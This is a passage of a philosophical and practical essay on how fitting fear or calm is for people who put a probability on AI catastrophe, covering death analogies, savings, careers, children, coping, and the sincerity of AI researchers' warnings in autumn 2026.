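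Part of the shock, however, comes from learning something new. A 40-year-old who expected to live to 80 and now has six months left has lost almost forty years of life. To find out whether they had failed to take in that they would die, the doctor would have to tell them something they already believed, such as that they will die at 80. Some people would probably still be shaken, but most of the terror in the consulting room is a reasonable response to dying much earlier than they expected.

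Some of the calm may also be fitting. A death at 80 is usually less bad than a death at 40, because the person has had most of what a life can offer. People plan for a life of about eighty years when they have children, write wills and train successors. On Fritz's account, anxiety fits what is uncertain. We know we will die, so sadness may fit that better, while anxiety fits the questions of when and how.

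Death is a poor guide to AI risk. Unlike death, a catastrophe in 2066 is uncertain, which is what makes anxiety fitting, and nobody has arranged their life around it. Someone at peace with dying at 80 has accepted something inevitable. Accepting a 10% chance of catastrophe in the same way would mean giving up on the 90% chance of avoiding it.

Much of our calm about death is probably fitting, but most of us have probably thought about death too little to know how much. *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* offers a sensible response, which is that telling people they ought to fear something can be a fair way of asking them to make a deliberate effort to imagine it. It is reasonable to ask the 35-year-old to spend an afternoon honestly trying to imagine 2066, which may or may not leave them frightened.

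### What a shared catastrophe adds

Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the survival of other people after our own death, which he calls the "afterlife", matters to us more than we realise. He asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life and die peacefully, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days later. The asteroid would not shorten their own lives, but Scheffler expects that most people would be horrified, and that many would lose interest in projects such as looking for a cure for cancer or reforming a government.

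Some of the horror would be for friends and children who die in the collision. Scheffler therefore adds another case, adapted from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He thinks people would still find this devastating and that many activities would come to seem pointless.

Everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years, and hardly anyone calls that a catastrophe. If people could no longer have children, everyone now alive would still die at the same times, but we would see it as a catastrophe. Scheffler infers that, in some ways, it matters more to us that future strangers will be born than that we ourselves survive. If he is right, being calm about our own deaths doesn't justify being calm about the end of humanity, since our calm depends partly on assuming that humanity will go on.

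Critics doubt that so much would lose its value. Harry Frankfurt replied that people would still have reason to care about music, friendship and the relief of pain, none of which depends on a next generation. Susan Wolf hoped that people would rally and look after one another. She also discussed the scene in *Annie Hall* in which the young Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Alvy seems silly, but if humanity's end in billions of years is no reason to stop doing homework, it isn't obvious why an end next month should make everything else pointless. Mark Johnston compared Scheffler's view to a Ponzi scheme. If each generation's life has value only because of the next, the last generation's life has none, and so neither does the life of any generation before it.

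The date matters more here than Alvy's example suggests. A new cancer drug may take 15 years to develop. If humanity ended in 2066, the drug would still help patients for 25 years, but if humanity ended in 2030, it would never be finished. An earlier end ruins more of what people are doing now, so there is reason to dread it more even without near bias.

Scheffler's cases also differ from the forty-year case because the end is certain in his, while the 35-year-old thinks there is a 90% chance that people will carry on. And an AI catastrophe might leave survivors. If it killed five billion people, about three billion would remain, with children, libraries and perhaps a reason to keep looking for cures. If AI took permanent control without killing anyone, babies would still be born, but they might have no say in what happened to them. Scheffler's asteroid and infertility cases don't help much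 in deciding whether that would make today's work on a constitution or a school pointless.

### At 75, at 35 and at birth

Suppose three people agree on a 10% chance of catastrophe in 2066. One is 75, another is 35, and the third has just had a baby. The table gives rough estimates, based on recent American death rates, of what the first two people and the baby would each lose if the catastrophe killed everyone.

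| Age today | Age in 2066 | Chance of living that long otherwise | Years of life lost in the catastrophe | Average loss from a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 115 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 35 | 75 | about 69% | about 12 | about 10 months |
| Newborn | 40 | about 95% | about 40 | nearly 4 years |

For comparison, a 10% risk of dying next year would shorten the 35-year-old's life by about four and a half years on average. They can therefore fear for their own life much less over a catastrophe in 2066 than over one next year, without near bias. By 2066 they may already have died of something else, and if not, they will be older and will have had the years in between.

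The 75-year-old has nothing to fear for themselves, but they may still care what happens to the world after they die without being irrational. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes his strong wish that Venice never be destroyed, even after his death. He considers a theory on which a flood after he died would make his life go worse only if he had spent his life trying to save the city. By that standard, a 75-year-old who has spent a career building a hospital or a political party has something of their own at stake in 2066.

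The parent's position changed when the baby was born, although they learned nothing new about AI. The probability is still 10%, but the child will be 40 in 2066 and may have children too. On average, the baby stands to lose nearly five times as many years as the 35-year-old.

If fear should match how bad the catastrophe would be for the world, all three people should be equally afraid, because they are thinking about the same event. If it may also depend on what a person cares about, the parent's extra fear is fitting. Pál-Wallin (2025), in *Affective Engagement*, rejects the common view that emotions are fitting because they represent the world accurately. It seems hard to deny that fitting fear depends to some extent on what we care about. When a school bus crashes, the parents of the children on board are more frightened than others who hear the news, and nobody thinks they have misjudged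 the accident.

Parents can be near-biased about their children too. Sung (2023) observes in *Time Bias and Altruism* that people often care more about the near future of others than about their distant future. A parent may lie awake over a child's fever and give no thought to the child's life at 40. But the same parent may already be saving for the child's education, which suggests that distance in time alone doesn't stop them caring.

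Sung also argues that people who discount their own distant future should, beyond a certain point, care more about the present suffering of others than about their distant selves. A 35-year-old who is unconcerned about dying at 75 because it is so far away therefore has more reason to help people who are suffering now, and can't use the same attitude to excuse indifference to others.

Age alone also doesn't determine how much fear is fitting, because the 75-year-old may be the baby's grandparent. They will almost certainly not live to 2066, but they can be as afraid for the child as the parent is.

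## How much to change one's life

Even if the 35-year-old is right to fear a catastrophe in 2066, they still have to decide how much of their ordinary life to give up. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches people to reason better, had met people who put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an "emergency". In *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022), she offered two principles for deciding when that makes sense.

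### Borrowing from the future

Salamon's first principle is that the right response depends on how long the emergency will last. People can get more done for a while if they skip meals, sleep or leisure, stop exercising or cleaning the house, run up credit card debt, or call in favours from friends. She calls this "borrowing from the future", because it leaves them worse off later. Staying up all night may help someone who has five hours to finish a task, but someone with a year will probably get more done by sleeping normally.

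Neglecting one's health, friends and finances does harm at different times. People feel a lost night's sleep the next day, a lack of exercise may take months to show, and friends may put up with neglect for years before they drift away. The effect of debt is the easiest to calculate. At 20% interest, an unpaid credit card balance of $1,000 grows to $1,200 in a year, about $6,200 in ten years and nearly $1.5 million in forty.

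Her second principle is that it also matters how well we know what would help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what they need, so it may be worth working long hours at a job that leaves them too tired to think. When nobody knows how to solve a problem, people should hold on to their health, curiosity, friendships and general skills, which are more likely to be useful than anything they could gain by sacrificing them. A nurse who knows of nothing she can do about AI has no reason to give up sleep for it, even if she expects the catastrophe next year.

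In 2022 Salamon thought the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than thirty. She thought many people who were wearing themselves out would have done at least as much good, even within five years, by becoming more capable in general. She wanted people to learn science and engineering, practise finishing projects together and become more honest with one another. Her advice depended less on the dates than on her view that nobody had an accurate idea of how to make AI safe, so the forecasts made in 2026, which put the danger sooner, don't overturn it by themselves. But some people now have well-defined jobs with deadlines. A METR investigator with 11 weeks to examine a company's data, for example, might sensibly work late.

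Salamon adds that an emergency can improve someone's habits. People who have nearly died sometimes drop pointless obligations and pay more attention to what they care about. Someone who responds to AI risk this way might make friends now instead of later, or try research that could fail. She distinguishes this from borrowing by whether the person is building up their long-term abilities or running them down. A person is borrowing if they live on stimulants in a filthy house and have no time for exercise or a textbook.

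### When overwork pays

Suppose overwork raises a person's output by 30% for six months and then leaves it 20% below normal. Those six months add 1.8 months of normal work (6 × 0.3). After that, the person loses 0.2 months of work every month, which uses up the gain in nine months.

| Time since the sprint began | Total gain or loss, in months of normal work |
|---|---|
| 6 months | +1.8 |
| 12 months | +0.6 |
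| 15 months | 0 |
| 2 years | −1.8 |
| 5 years | −9 |

The sprint therefore increases total output only if the deadline is less than fifteen months away. But this assumes that the person never recovers. If their output returns to normal after six months, they lose only 1.2 months of work and still gain 0.6 months overall, however far away the deadline is. All these numbers are invented, and Salamon's evidence of lasting damage comes from what she has seen and been told.

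If the damage does last, sprinting makes sense only if a person is very sure the deadline is close. Suppose the deadline is either one year away or five. Sprinting gains 0.6 months of work in the first case and loses 9 in the second, so the person would have to be about 94% sure that the deadline is a year away for sprinting to be worthwhile. If work mattered ten times as much in the one-year case, perhaps because so few people would have time to help, they would still need to be 60% sure.

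One reader of Salamon's essay thought a high level of burnout might be worth it, because some people are good enough for a job in AI safety if they work 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. If many others will join the field later, these people's work is worth most now, so it might be best for them to try the job and leave if they can't keep it up. Salamon agreed that long hours could make sense if only one engineering project mattered and it would last a year or two. But she had made a similar assumption in 2009, when she told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, perhaps ten, because after that she would be a negligible part of the effort. In 2022 she still thought her contribution mattered. She also argued that the field needs people who can notice when a project no longer makes sense, and she expected people working 35 hours a week to notice this more often than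 people working 60.

Schmied (2026), in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, extends this last point to people who never burn out. People who work on AI safety can't be sure whether they are helping or doing harm. Bad regulation can make things worse, activists can turn the public against their cause, and concern about safety played some part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied argues that the harder people push towards a goal, the more they distort the evidence to justify it and the less time they have to question it.

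Schmied quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who thinks the odds that such work does good are "worse than 51/49". Suppose a project has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is 2% of that of a project certain to help. Working 30% harder raises this to 2.6%, while thinking carefully and choosing a project with a 53% chance of helping raises it to 6%. If tiredness leads someone to choose a project with only a 49% chance of helping, the extra effort increases the expected harm.

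This is a good reason to leave time for doubt, but less clearly a reason to try less hard. As one reader replied, questioning a plan is itself hard work, and the real danger is rushing in a direction chosen long ago. Schmied was also unhappy with the framing, and doesn't claim to know how much less hard people should try.

### Planning for a future that may not come

Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) reaches conclusions similar to Salamon's, although he thinks catastrophe is very likely if people build AGI soon. His central claim is that "Normal Life is Worth Living", even for someone who expects doom fairly soon. A normal future may still happen, and people who haven't prepared for one become anxious as the bills come in. They worry the people who love them and lose touch with everyone else. They also find it hard to admit a mistake once its consequences are dire.

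He also thinks there is no good way to trade a normal future for extra happiness now. Living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, and then it feels empty. Even the shortest timelines he had seen, with doom likely within a decade, were long enough that people who lived this way would face the consequences.

On money, he advises people to keep saving most of what they normally would and to avoid debt, except for a mortgage. Someone who expects the world to end before 2033 gains little from a loan due that year if they mean to repay it should the world survive, because they have to start putting money aside well before then. Retirement savings are also easier to get at than they seem. An American who empties a retirement account early pays tax and a 10% penalty, but after some years the account's tax advantages outweigh the penalty.

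The advice is now more than three years old. In a later comment on the post that appears to be his own, Mowshowitz no longer endorsed quite everything in it, but said that its core messages still seemed true and that it should be updated for 2025. A reader agreed, because the post had treated it as plausible that AI would run out of data or be held back by regulation, and that now seemed less likely. Mowshowitz has since listed the post among those he believes still hold up. Growing evidence that AI is speeding up its own development has made a normal future less likely, but living for years as though there won't be one still affects people in the same way.

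### One year, ten years and forty

The 35-year-old, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, should provide for themselves in much the same way whenever it might come. They have a 90% chance of needing a pension, a healthy body and friends, whether the danger is next year or in 2066. The date matters more to someone who thinks catastrophe is probable. The table shows how a 35-year-old who puts the chance at 80% might respond to different dates.

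| Choice | Catastrophe expected in 1 year | In 10 years | In 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Normal, apart from a few late nights | Normal | Normal |
| Savings | Could skip a year, but should avoid debt | Less than usual | Almost as usual, since they need money until 75 |
| Training | A few weeks | A few years, if it makes a big difference | Any length |
| Career | Change jobs only to help at once | Choose work that pays off within several years | Slow careers are open |
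| Children | A child born next year would be a baby | The child would be about 9 | The child would be about 39 |

The expected date of the threat doesn't change the case for sleeping well, because the benefit comes the next day. The same is true of most things that make a person healthy, honest or pleasant to live with. The date matters most for choices that require a sacrifice now and bring benefits only after many years.

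**Savings.** *How much money should we be saving for retirement* proposes that people estimate the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would otherwise save. According to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, there is roughly an even chance of AGI by 2058, when the 35-year-old will be 67. If AGI counts as transforming the world, they would save about half the usual amount under this rule.

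A 10% chance of catastrophe could justify cutting savings by only about 10%. The rest of the cut in the post's rule assumes that if AI goes well, everyone will be so rich that savings won't matter. The post admits that governments might not share the wealth generously, and suggests that people should probably save somewhat more than the rule gives. Saving too little is also the worse mistake, because it could leave someone poor for twenty years, while saving too much means missing some holidays.

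Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has stopped saving. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks it more than 50% likely that humanity has less than ten years left. Ten years without saving is expensive if the world survives. For someone who saves the same amount every year from 35 to 67 and earns 4% above inflation, savings from the first ten years provide about 45% of the final sum, because they have the longest time to grow.

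In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (November 2026) asked whether earlier forecasts had led other LessWrong users to save or work less. One of the two people who replied was trying to be more careful with money because they expected strange times. They argued that someone who puts the chance of dying within two years at 80% should still prepare to survive, since they would have most of their life left if they survived.

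**Training and careers.** Suppose training takes d years, during which a person does no useful work, and afterwards they get k times as much done each year. If T years remain, the training pays when k × (T − d) is greater than T, or

T > d × k / (k − 1).

A four-year course that makes someone 50% more productive is worth taking only if more than twelve years remain. If it doubles their output, the threshold falls to eight years. With ten years left, the decision therefore depends on how good the course is. People who want to reduce the risk should count the years until the point of no return, which might fall in the 2040s for a catastrophe in 2066. That still leaves the 35-year-old time for a four-year course and a decade or more of work.

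The formula covers only work on the threat. A person who trains as an electrician will still earn a living if the catastrophe never comes, so the training could be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is probable in ten years.

**Children.** Mowshowitz advises people who want children to have them. He says he would rather exist for a while than never exist, and that children give their parents hope and a reason to step up. He would reconsider this advice only for the very few people with a unique chance to help. Salamon also opposes setting aside romantic and family plans because of AI. She suspects that people who put aside their deepest goals find it harder to care about anything, though she says this is probably her hardest opinion to justify.

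Several of Mowshowitz's readers disagreed. One wanted children but didn't want them to die young, and another feared that AI might make a child suffer terribly without killing it. Both objections concern the child's welfare rather than the parents' time or money, so telling these readers that children make life better doesn't answer them. The first objection is much stronger if the catastrophe is ten years away rather than forty. The probability of catastrophe matters at least as much. If it is 10%, the child would very likely have an ordinary lifespan, and if AI goes well, perhaps a much longer one.

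Waiting for clearer evidence also has drawbacks. A woman of 35 who waits ten years to see what happens with AI may no longer be able to have a child, and forecasters may still disagree by then.

### Whether mood should follow the state of the world

People can keep their jobs, savings and family plans and still be miserable about AI. Soares gave advice about this too, in an essay he wrote years before his recent remarks on retirement. He imagines that everyone has a "grim-o-meter" that measures how bad things are. When a student hears that they may fail a class, they become a little grimmer, and this helps them work. Many people try to set the meter by the state of the whole world, and feel guilty if an earthquake in another country doesn't make them grim for long enough. They behave like a film detective who can't relax until a kidnapped child is safe.

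Soares thinks it is a terrible plan for people to set how grim they feel by the state of the world. Grimness has perhaps twelve levels, which might be enough for one kidnapping but can't represent the troubles of billions of people. A person who followed this plan would either stay at the maximum for a lifetime or change mood with news that has nothing to do with their day. He advises people to be grimmer when the work in front of them is hard and to relax when they can rest. He thinks a person can look at the bad things in the world, feel determined to change them, and then go on a picnic.

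This advice concerns which feelings are useful and leaves open how much fear is fitting. It also assumes that people can disconnect the meter when they choose. Someone who agreed with the essay complained that they couldn't, and asked others how to do it. One person suggested starting on a chosen project as soon as there was free time, before the sadness could take over. Another found that doing what they could about the problem helped most.

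Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, has argued that strong feelings can be rational. According to LessWrong's summary of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a rational belief that something good has happened leads to rational happiness. By the same reasoning, a well-founded belief that everyone may die makes grief rational. But emotions, according to the summary, shouldn't change our beliefs about events they don't affect, so feeling terrible about AI is no evidence that the catastrophe is near.

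These views are easier to reconcile than they first appear, since a feeling can fit the facts without having to be there all day.

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), describes how he copes with expecting the world to end. As a writer, he finds the character who goes mad before the apocalypse a cliché and refuses to act that way. He tries not to make the end of the world a story about himself and his feelings. He also decides to stay sane, which for him means never rehearsing the idea that he will break down when things get worse. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing it and letting the picture turn into movement. He expects his methods to work for almost no one else.

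Some readers thought Yudkowsky had set too low a standard for staying sane. One pointed out that people may not know what a sane response is to a situation unlike any they have prepared for. This is especially hard for someone whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a world that lasts. Another argued that staying sane requires people to keep learning about their situation, as well as avoiding melodrama. Yudkowsky describes brushing off journalists who ask how he is coping. If one of them had become worried and wanted to help, his contempt would have lost him an ally.

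A more general concern is that people won't act unless they feel afraid. Elke Weber argued similarly about climate change that people take precautions when they feel worried. But fear may be needed only at the start. Someone who spends one frightened evening reading about AI and sets up a monthly donation can keep giving for years, even if they never feel frightened again. A job, a promise to a colleague or a weekly meeting can also keep people working after the fear fades.

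People who judge something to be urgent can also act on it without much sign of panic. Jeff Kaufman and his wife had given away half their income since 2014. In 2025, as he explains in *Donating 80% while it still counts*, they drew on their savings to give 81%, because they could afford it and donating seemed very urgent. They were borrowing from the future in Salamon's sense, but they knew what they wanted the money to do and had enough savings to spare some. Reading about it made another commenter slightly anxious about their own much smaller retirement fund.

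### Living with the expectation

Some people's timelines have changed too quickly for them to adjust calmly. In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person says theirs shortened by about twenty years in a few months, which they compared to being diagnosed with a terminal illness that few others could understand. Counselling and antidepressants helped. They still save for retirement in case the forecast is wrong, but they spend more freely, throw more parties with people they love, and have moved into AI work. While grieving, they made most of the practical changes that make sense at a ten-year horizon.

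Others are calm because they never expected to be safe. *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom* describes interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and aren't distressed about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, has multiple sclerosis and regards ageing, his illness and AI as three terminal conditions. Ozy objected that losing 42 of an expected 47 years would be very upsetting. The interviewees answered that they had always lived with the risk of losing those years to a car accident or cancer.

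One of Ozy's readers couldn't accept this. The reader found life worthwhile partly because they expected people to remember their work, and an AI that destroyed everything would take that away too. Like Scheffler's cases, this suggests that making peace with one's own death doesn't prepare a person for the loss of everyone else.

*A Way To Be Okay* (2023) offers comfort that doesn't depend on whether humanity survives. Its author advises schoolchildren not to put their "victory conditions" in someone else's head, for example by deciding to be happy only if a parent apologises. Similarly, nobody can guarantee humanity's survival, so a person who has to save the world to feel all right will probably never feel all right. They can, however, achieve the goal of doing their best. The author fears dying before their own child turns twelve but still finds joy in the present.

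People can easily say "I did my best" without checking what their work achieved. A surgeon who judged operations only by effort would learn nothing from the patients who died. People who follow this advice still need to check whether their work is reducing the risk, even if they don't judge their life by the answer. They also need to allow for rest, since the author says a person's best depends on their real limits.

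Much of this advice comes from people who have a lot of freedom to rearrange their lives. Ozy's article calls AI doom "a remarkably cozy catastrophe" because the people with time to worry about it mostly live in peace and comfort. *The cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* says the article is hard to tell from satire. The mockery doesn't show that the advice is wrong, but a nurse with two small children can't change careers or spend more on parties as easily as a software engineer can.

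The changes still open to nearly everyone are small. *You will be OK* suggests that readers will probably be OK and should spend most of their time acting as if that were true. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* rejects bucket lists because they make the author anxious. The author would rather have three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday and let the weeks go by without counting them. Mowshowitz would do a few of the most important items on such a list sooner, which does little harm if the world carries on. A 35-year-old who has always wanted to see Japan could go at 37 instead of 60 and still keep paying into a pension.

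## Whether calm shows that a person does not believe

Someone who expects a catastrophe and still pays into a pension may be following good advice, but they can seem insincere to an outsider. In the autumn of 2026, many outsiders suspected the people who build AI of this kind of insincerity.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and announced on X that those who develop AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives who speak in measured terms to the press admit in private that they are afraid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that two colleagues supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on giving AI the goals its makers intend), replied that "we really do earnestly believe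 AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that generally "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

According to NDTV, Hubinger added that the risk from present models is low and that his worry is superintelligence produced by AI that improves itself. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* described the replies to Coxon as more shocking than his resignation.

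In November, after the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris said the threat could come much sooner. He thought there was a "very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers didn't intend) would stop people from going about life normally.

The two estimates cover different outcomes and periods. Hubinger's 10% is the chance of extinction over the decade, or about 1% a year if spread evenly. Shlegeris's 20% is for a single year, but it includes wars and the release of biological weapons, which many people might survive.

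### The argument from calm

In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) quotes Hubinger and Shlegeris on human extinction and is struck by their tone. He says Hubinger mentions it as if it were a fun fact about his colleagues, while Shlegeris surrounds it with careful qualifications. Wennerberg says that he and most other people would be distraught if they thought there was a 10% to 50% chance of extinction next year. Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, also wondered what sort of person expects the apocalypse and responds with a long, carefully worded post.

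Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere and asks why they find it so hard to convince anyone of it. A less charitable reader could argue as follows:

1. Anyone who sincerely believed that AI might kill everyone would be very frightened or would do something drastic.
2. The researchers who give these warnings are not very frightened and do nothing drastic.
3. So they don't sincerely believe it.

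The argument is valid, but its second premise is doubtful, because a post on X is poor evidence of how worried its author is. Coxon says the fear is there in private, and Axios' reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked".

Some of them have also done something drastic. Coxon left the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his shares after six. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and Wennerberg says nobody would accuse them of not believing. But he also thinks the cause has driven them a little mad, which would count against their judgement. Believers therefore risk being called insincere if they stay calm and mad if they don't.

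### How frightened a believer would be

The first premise includes no date for the threat, and it is much more plausible for some dates than for others. How strongly calm indicates disbelief depends on how much more likely calm is in someone who doesn't believe than in someone who does.

Suppose we start with no idea whether a person is sincere, so we put the chance at 50%. Suppose also that 95% of people who don't believe in the threat would seem calm. The table uses invented figures for how many sincere believers would seem calm too.

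| When the threat is expected | Believers who would seem calm | Chance that a calm person is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 30% | 24% |
| Within 10 years | 70% | 42% |
| In about 40 years | 90% | 49% |

For the first row, the calculation is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.95), or 24%.

The premise that a person who believed in the threat would be frightened is strongest when the threat is within a year. A 20% chance of death within a year is slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette, and most people would expect a person facing it to be frightened. Even so, people waiting for the result of a cancer test go to work, as most Americans did during the Cuban missile crisis. If someone says 20%, seems unmoved and has changed none of their plans for the coming year, it is fair to wonder what they mean by the number.

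Spread over ten years, Hubinger's estimate adds about one percentage point to each person's chance of dying in a given year. An American man in his late fifties already has roughly that chance of dying from any cause, and few men of that age are overcome with fear. Since extinction would also kill everyone's children, we would expect it to trouble a believer more than their own mortality does. But a believer could be deeply troubled and still look much like anyone else on most days.

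For a 35-year-old who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% around 2066, forty years away, the premise that belief would produce visible alarm is close to false. If the risk is spread evenly over those years, their chance of dying in the catastrophe this year is about 0.26%. If the danger is confined to the 2060s, it is zero. The experiments with electric shocks also suggest that people become calmer when a wait is long or has no known end. They also have little drastic action to take, because a remedy that takes decades starts with studying, organising or voting, which look like ordinary life to others.

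The 35-year-old's calm on any one evening is therefore almost no evidence about what they believe. Their behaviour over many years would tell us more. If they reach 60 without ever having spent an hour thinking about the danger, donated money to reduce it or voted with it in mind, and could easily have done so, it becomes reasonable to doubt that they ever believed the danger was real.

### Why believers may be calm

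Wennerberg thinks AI safety researchers are calm because they value a cool head and have trained themselves to think about extinction in the abstract. He sees this discipline as their way of taking the danger seriously. Surgeons and air traffic controllers also train themselves to stay calm, and nobody concludes that a calm surgeon doubts the patient could die. The comparison is imperfect, because a surgeon's calm visibly helps the patient, while discussing extinction in a clinical tone may persuade the public that there is nothing to worry about.

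He also suspects that part of the attraction is the pleasure of a glorious role, fighting an evil machine army, and he finds it unsettling that researchers won't admit to enjoying it. His only evidence is the way they write. Even if he is right, enjoyment wouldn't show that they don't believe in the threat, just as a firefighter can love the job and still be sure that the building is burning.

Hubinger's remark about present models suggests a simpler reason for calm. What he fears doesn't exist yet, so nothing in front of him looks dangerous. Some people who work on AI risk have pictured the catastrophe to check whether they really believe in it, and they felt sadness more readily than panic. We might expect this if panic is a response to dangers that are minutes away.

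Others may be calm because they have found something to do. Few people doubt that Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) expect disaster, yet in September 2026 they marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

It is harder to explain why someone who expects disaster would help build the thing they fear. Wennerberg finds it very peculiar to come to terms with a possible apocalypse by taking a senior job at an AI company. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon explains that researchers see the hazards clearly but think a competitor will move faster if they stop.

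A safety researcher can stay at an AI company and still believe that AI is dangerous. If they think staying lowers the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, that is 80,000 expected lives saved out of eight billion. But they might also be helping the company move faster, which could cause more deaths than they prevent. Most people would also find it easy to accept an argument for keeping a well-paid and interesting job. Staying may therefore reflect bad reasoning about their own role rather than a belief that AI is safe. Coxon thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

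People who accept the danger can still disagree about drastic action. Some critics ask why believers don't turn to violence. Believers can be certain that the danger is real and still answer that violence is wrong and would discredit them.

### When missing fear is a warning sign

Calm is weak evidence about what a stranger believes, but it can be useful evidence about what we believe ourselves, because we know much more about our own case. The 35-year-old may have picked up the 10% from friends or a podcast and repeated it without asking what it would mean if it were true. Carlsmith, who argued that people should worry today if they can foresee being frightened later, discusses the conflict between abstract models and gut feelings in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*. A person can accept every step of a model and still feel that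 life will go on as usual. That feeling might be a sensible doubt about the model that they haven't yet put into words, or a failure to absorb the model.

In his 2023 advice to the worried, Zvi Mowshowitz says that many people suppress what they have learned about AI, keep it separate from the rest of their thinking and live as if the risk didn't exist. He grants that this protects them from despair and rash decisions, but says they lose the chance to help or to prepare.

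One way to tell the two apart is to ask how the person would respond to a different number. If the 35-year-old learned that the true figure was 0.1%, would they feel relieved or spend their time differently? If it were 50%, would they do anything they aren't doing now? Someone who answers no to all of these is not using the number for anything, whatever they feel.

Worried people can fail to adjust their concern to the probability of harm just as much as calm people can. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who had become fairly sure that AI would turn out safe by default. When he told others in the field, they replied that he couldn't be more than 99% sure and asked whether he shouldn't keep working because of the remaining 1%. The post acknowledges that 1% of an enormous harm is still enormous. But it argues that people should notice when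 their top priority has arguably become a hundred times less important, and that many in the community rely on the idea that only safety matters.

Forcing oneself to feel afraid wouldn't correct either mistake. Fear worked up to show that one holds a belief isn't evidence for or against that belief, and Mowshowitz warns against taking steps you can't undo to satisfy people who ask why you haven't taken them.

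### Putting money on it

Feelings are hard to observe, so critics often look at what believers do with their money. This seems to be a stricter test of belief, though financial choices also depend on interest rates, habit and the chance of being wrong.

Mowshowitz repeats a famous story that the nuclear planners at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, paid nothing into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. He gives no source, so the story is weak evidence. Nate Soares, who has stopped saving for retirement, is a better example, because his behaviour matches his stated belief.

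The test works much less well in the other direction. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should still save, so saving doesn't show that the 10% is insincere. Mowshowitz calls this kind of challenge a "gotcha" because it treats "the world might end" as "the world will definitely end soon". Critics who find nobody willing to stake their life on certain doom may then wrongly conclude that they can ignore the possibility of doom.

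If the predicted date is 2066, the test would reveal little even about someone who was certain of it. A 35-year-old who was sure that everyone would die that year would still turn 67 in 2058 and need money for eight years of retirement.

It is hard to bet on the end of the world because nobody can collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this problem by having the optimist, Caplan, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

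The bet amounts to a thirteen-year loan on which the borrower pays about 5.5% a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed $100 at 2% above inflation, he would have owed about $129 by 2030. A 65% chance of paying $200 has about the same expected cost as paying $129 for certain, so the bet would make financial sense for him only if he put the chance of doom above about 35%. But someone who could borrow only at 6% above inflation would benefit from the bet even if they thought there was no risk. The sum was also small enough for either man to have accepted the bet for fun or publicity.

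Such a bet is nearly useless when the date is forty years away. At 2% above inflation, a lender who gives someone $100 today should expect $221 in 2066. If both parties agreed on a 10% chance that nobody would be left to pay, the fair sum would rise to $245. The belief adds only $24, which matters less than other doubts, such as whether a 35-year-old borrower will live to 75 and whether their heirs would honour the bet.

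In a 2023 essay, the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish applied the test to financial markets as a whole. They argued that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because AI might raise future profits while higher interest rates made those profits worth less today.

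A simplified version of their formula is

r = ρ + δ + θ × g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's ordinary impatience, δ is the yearly chance of catastrophe and g is the yearly growth in what people can afford to consume. The last term, θ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The table takes ρ as 1%, θ as 1 and g as 2%, except where AI speeds up growth.

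| What investors expect | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| No transformation | 3% |
| AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year | 11% |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe, all in the next year | 13%, on a one-year loan |
| A 10% chance, spread over ten years | about 4% |
| A 10% chance, spread over forty years | about 3.3% |
| A 10% chance, all between years 36 and 45 | 3%, on any loan of up to 35 years |

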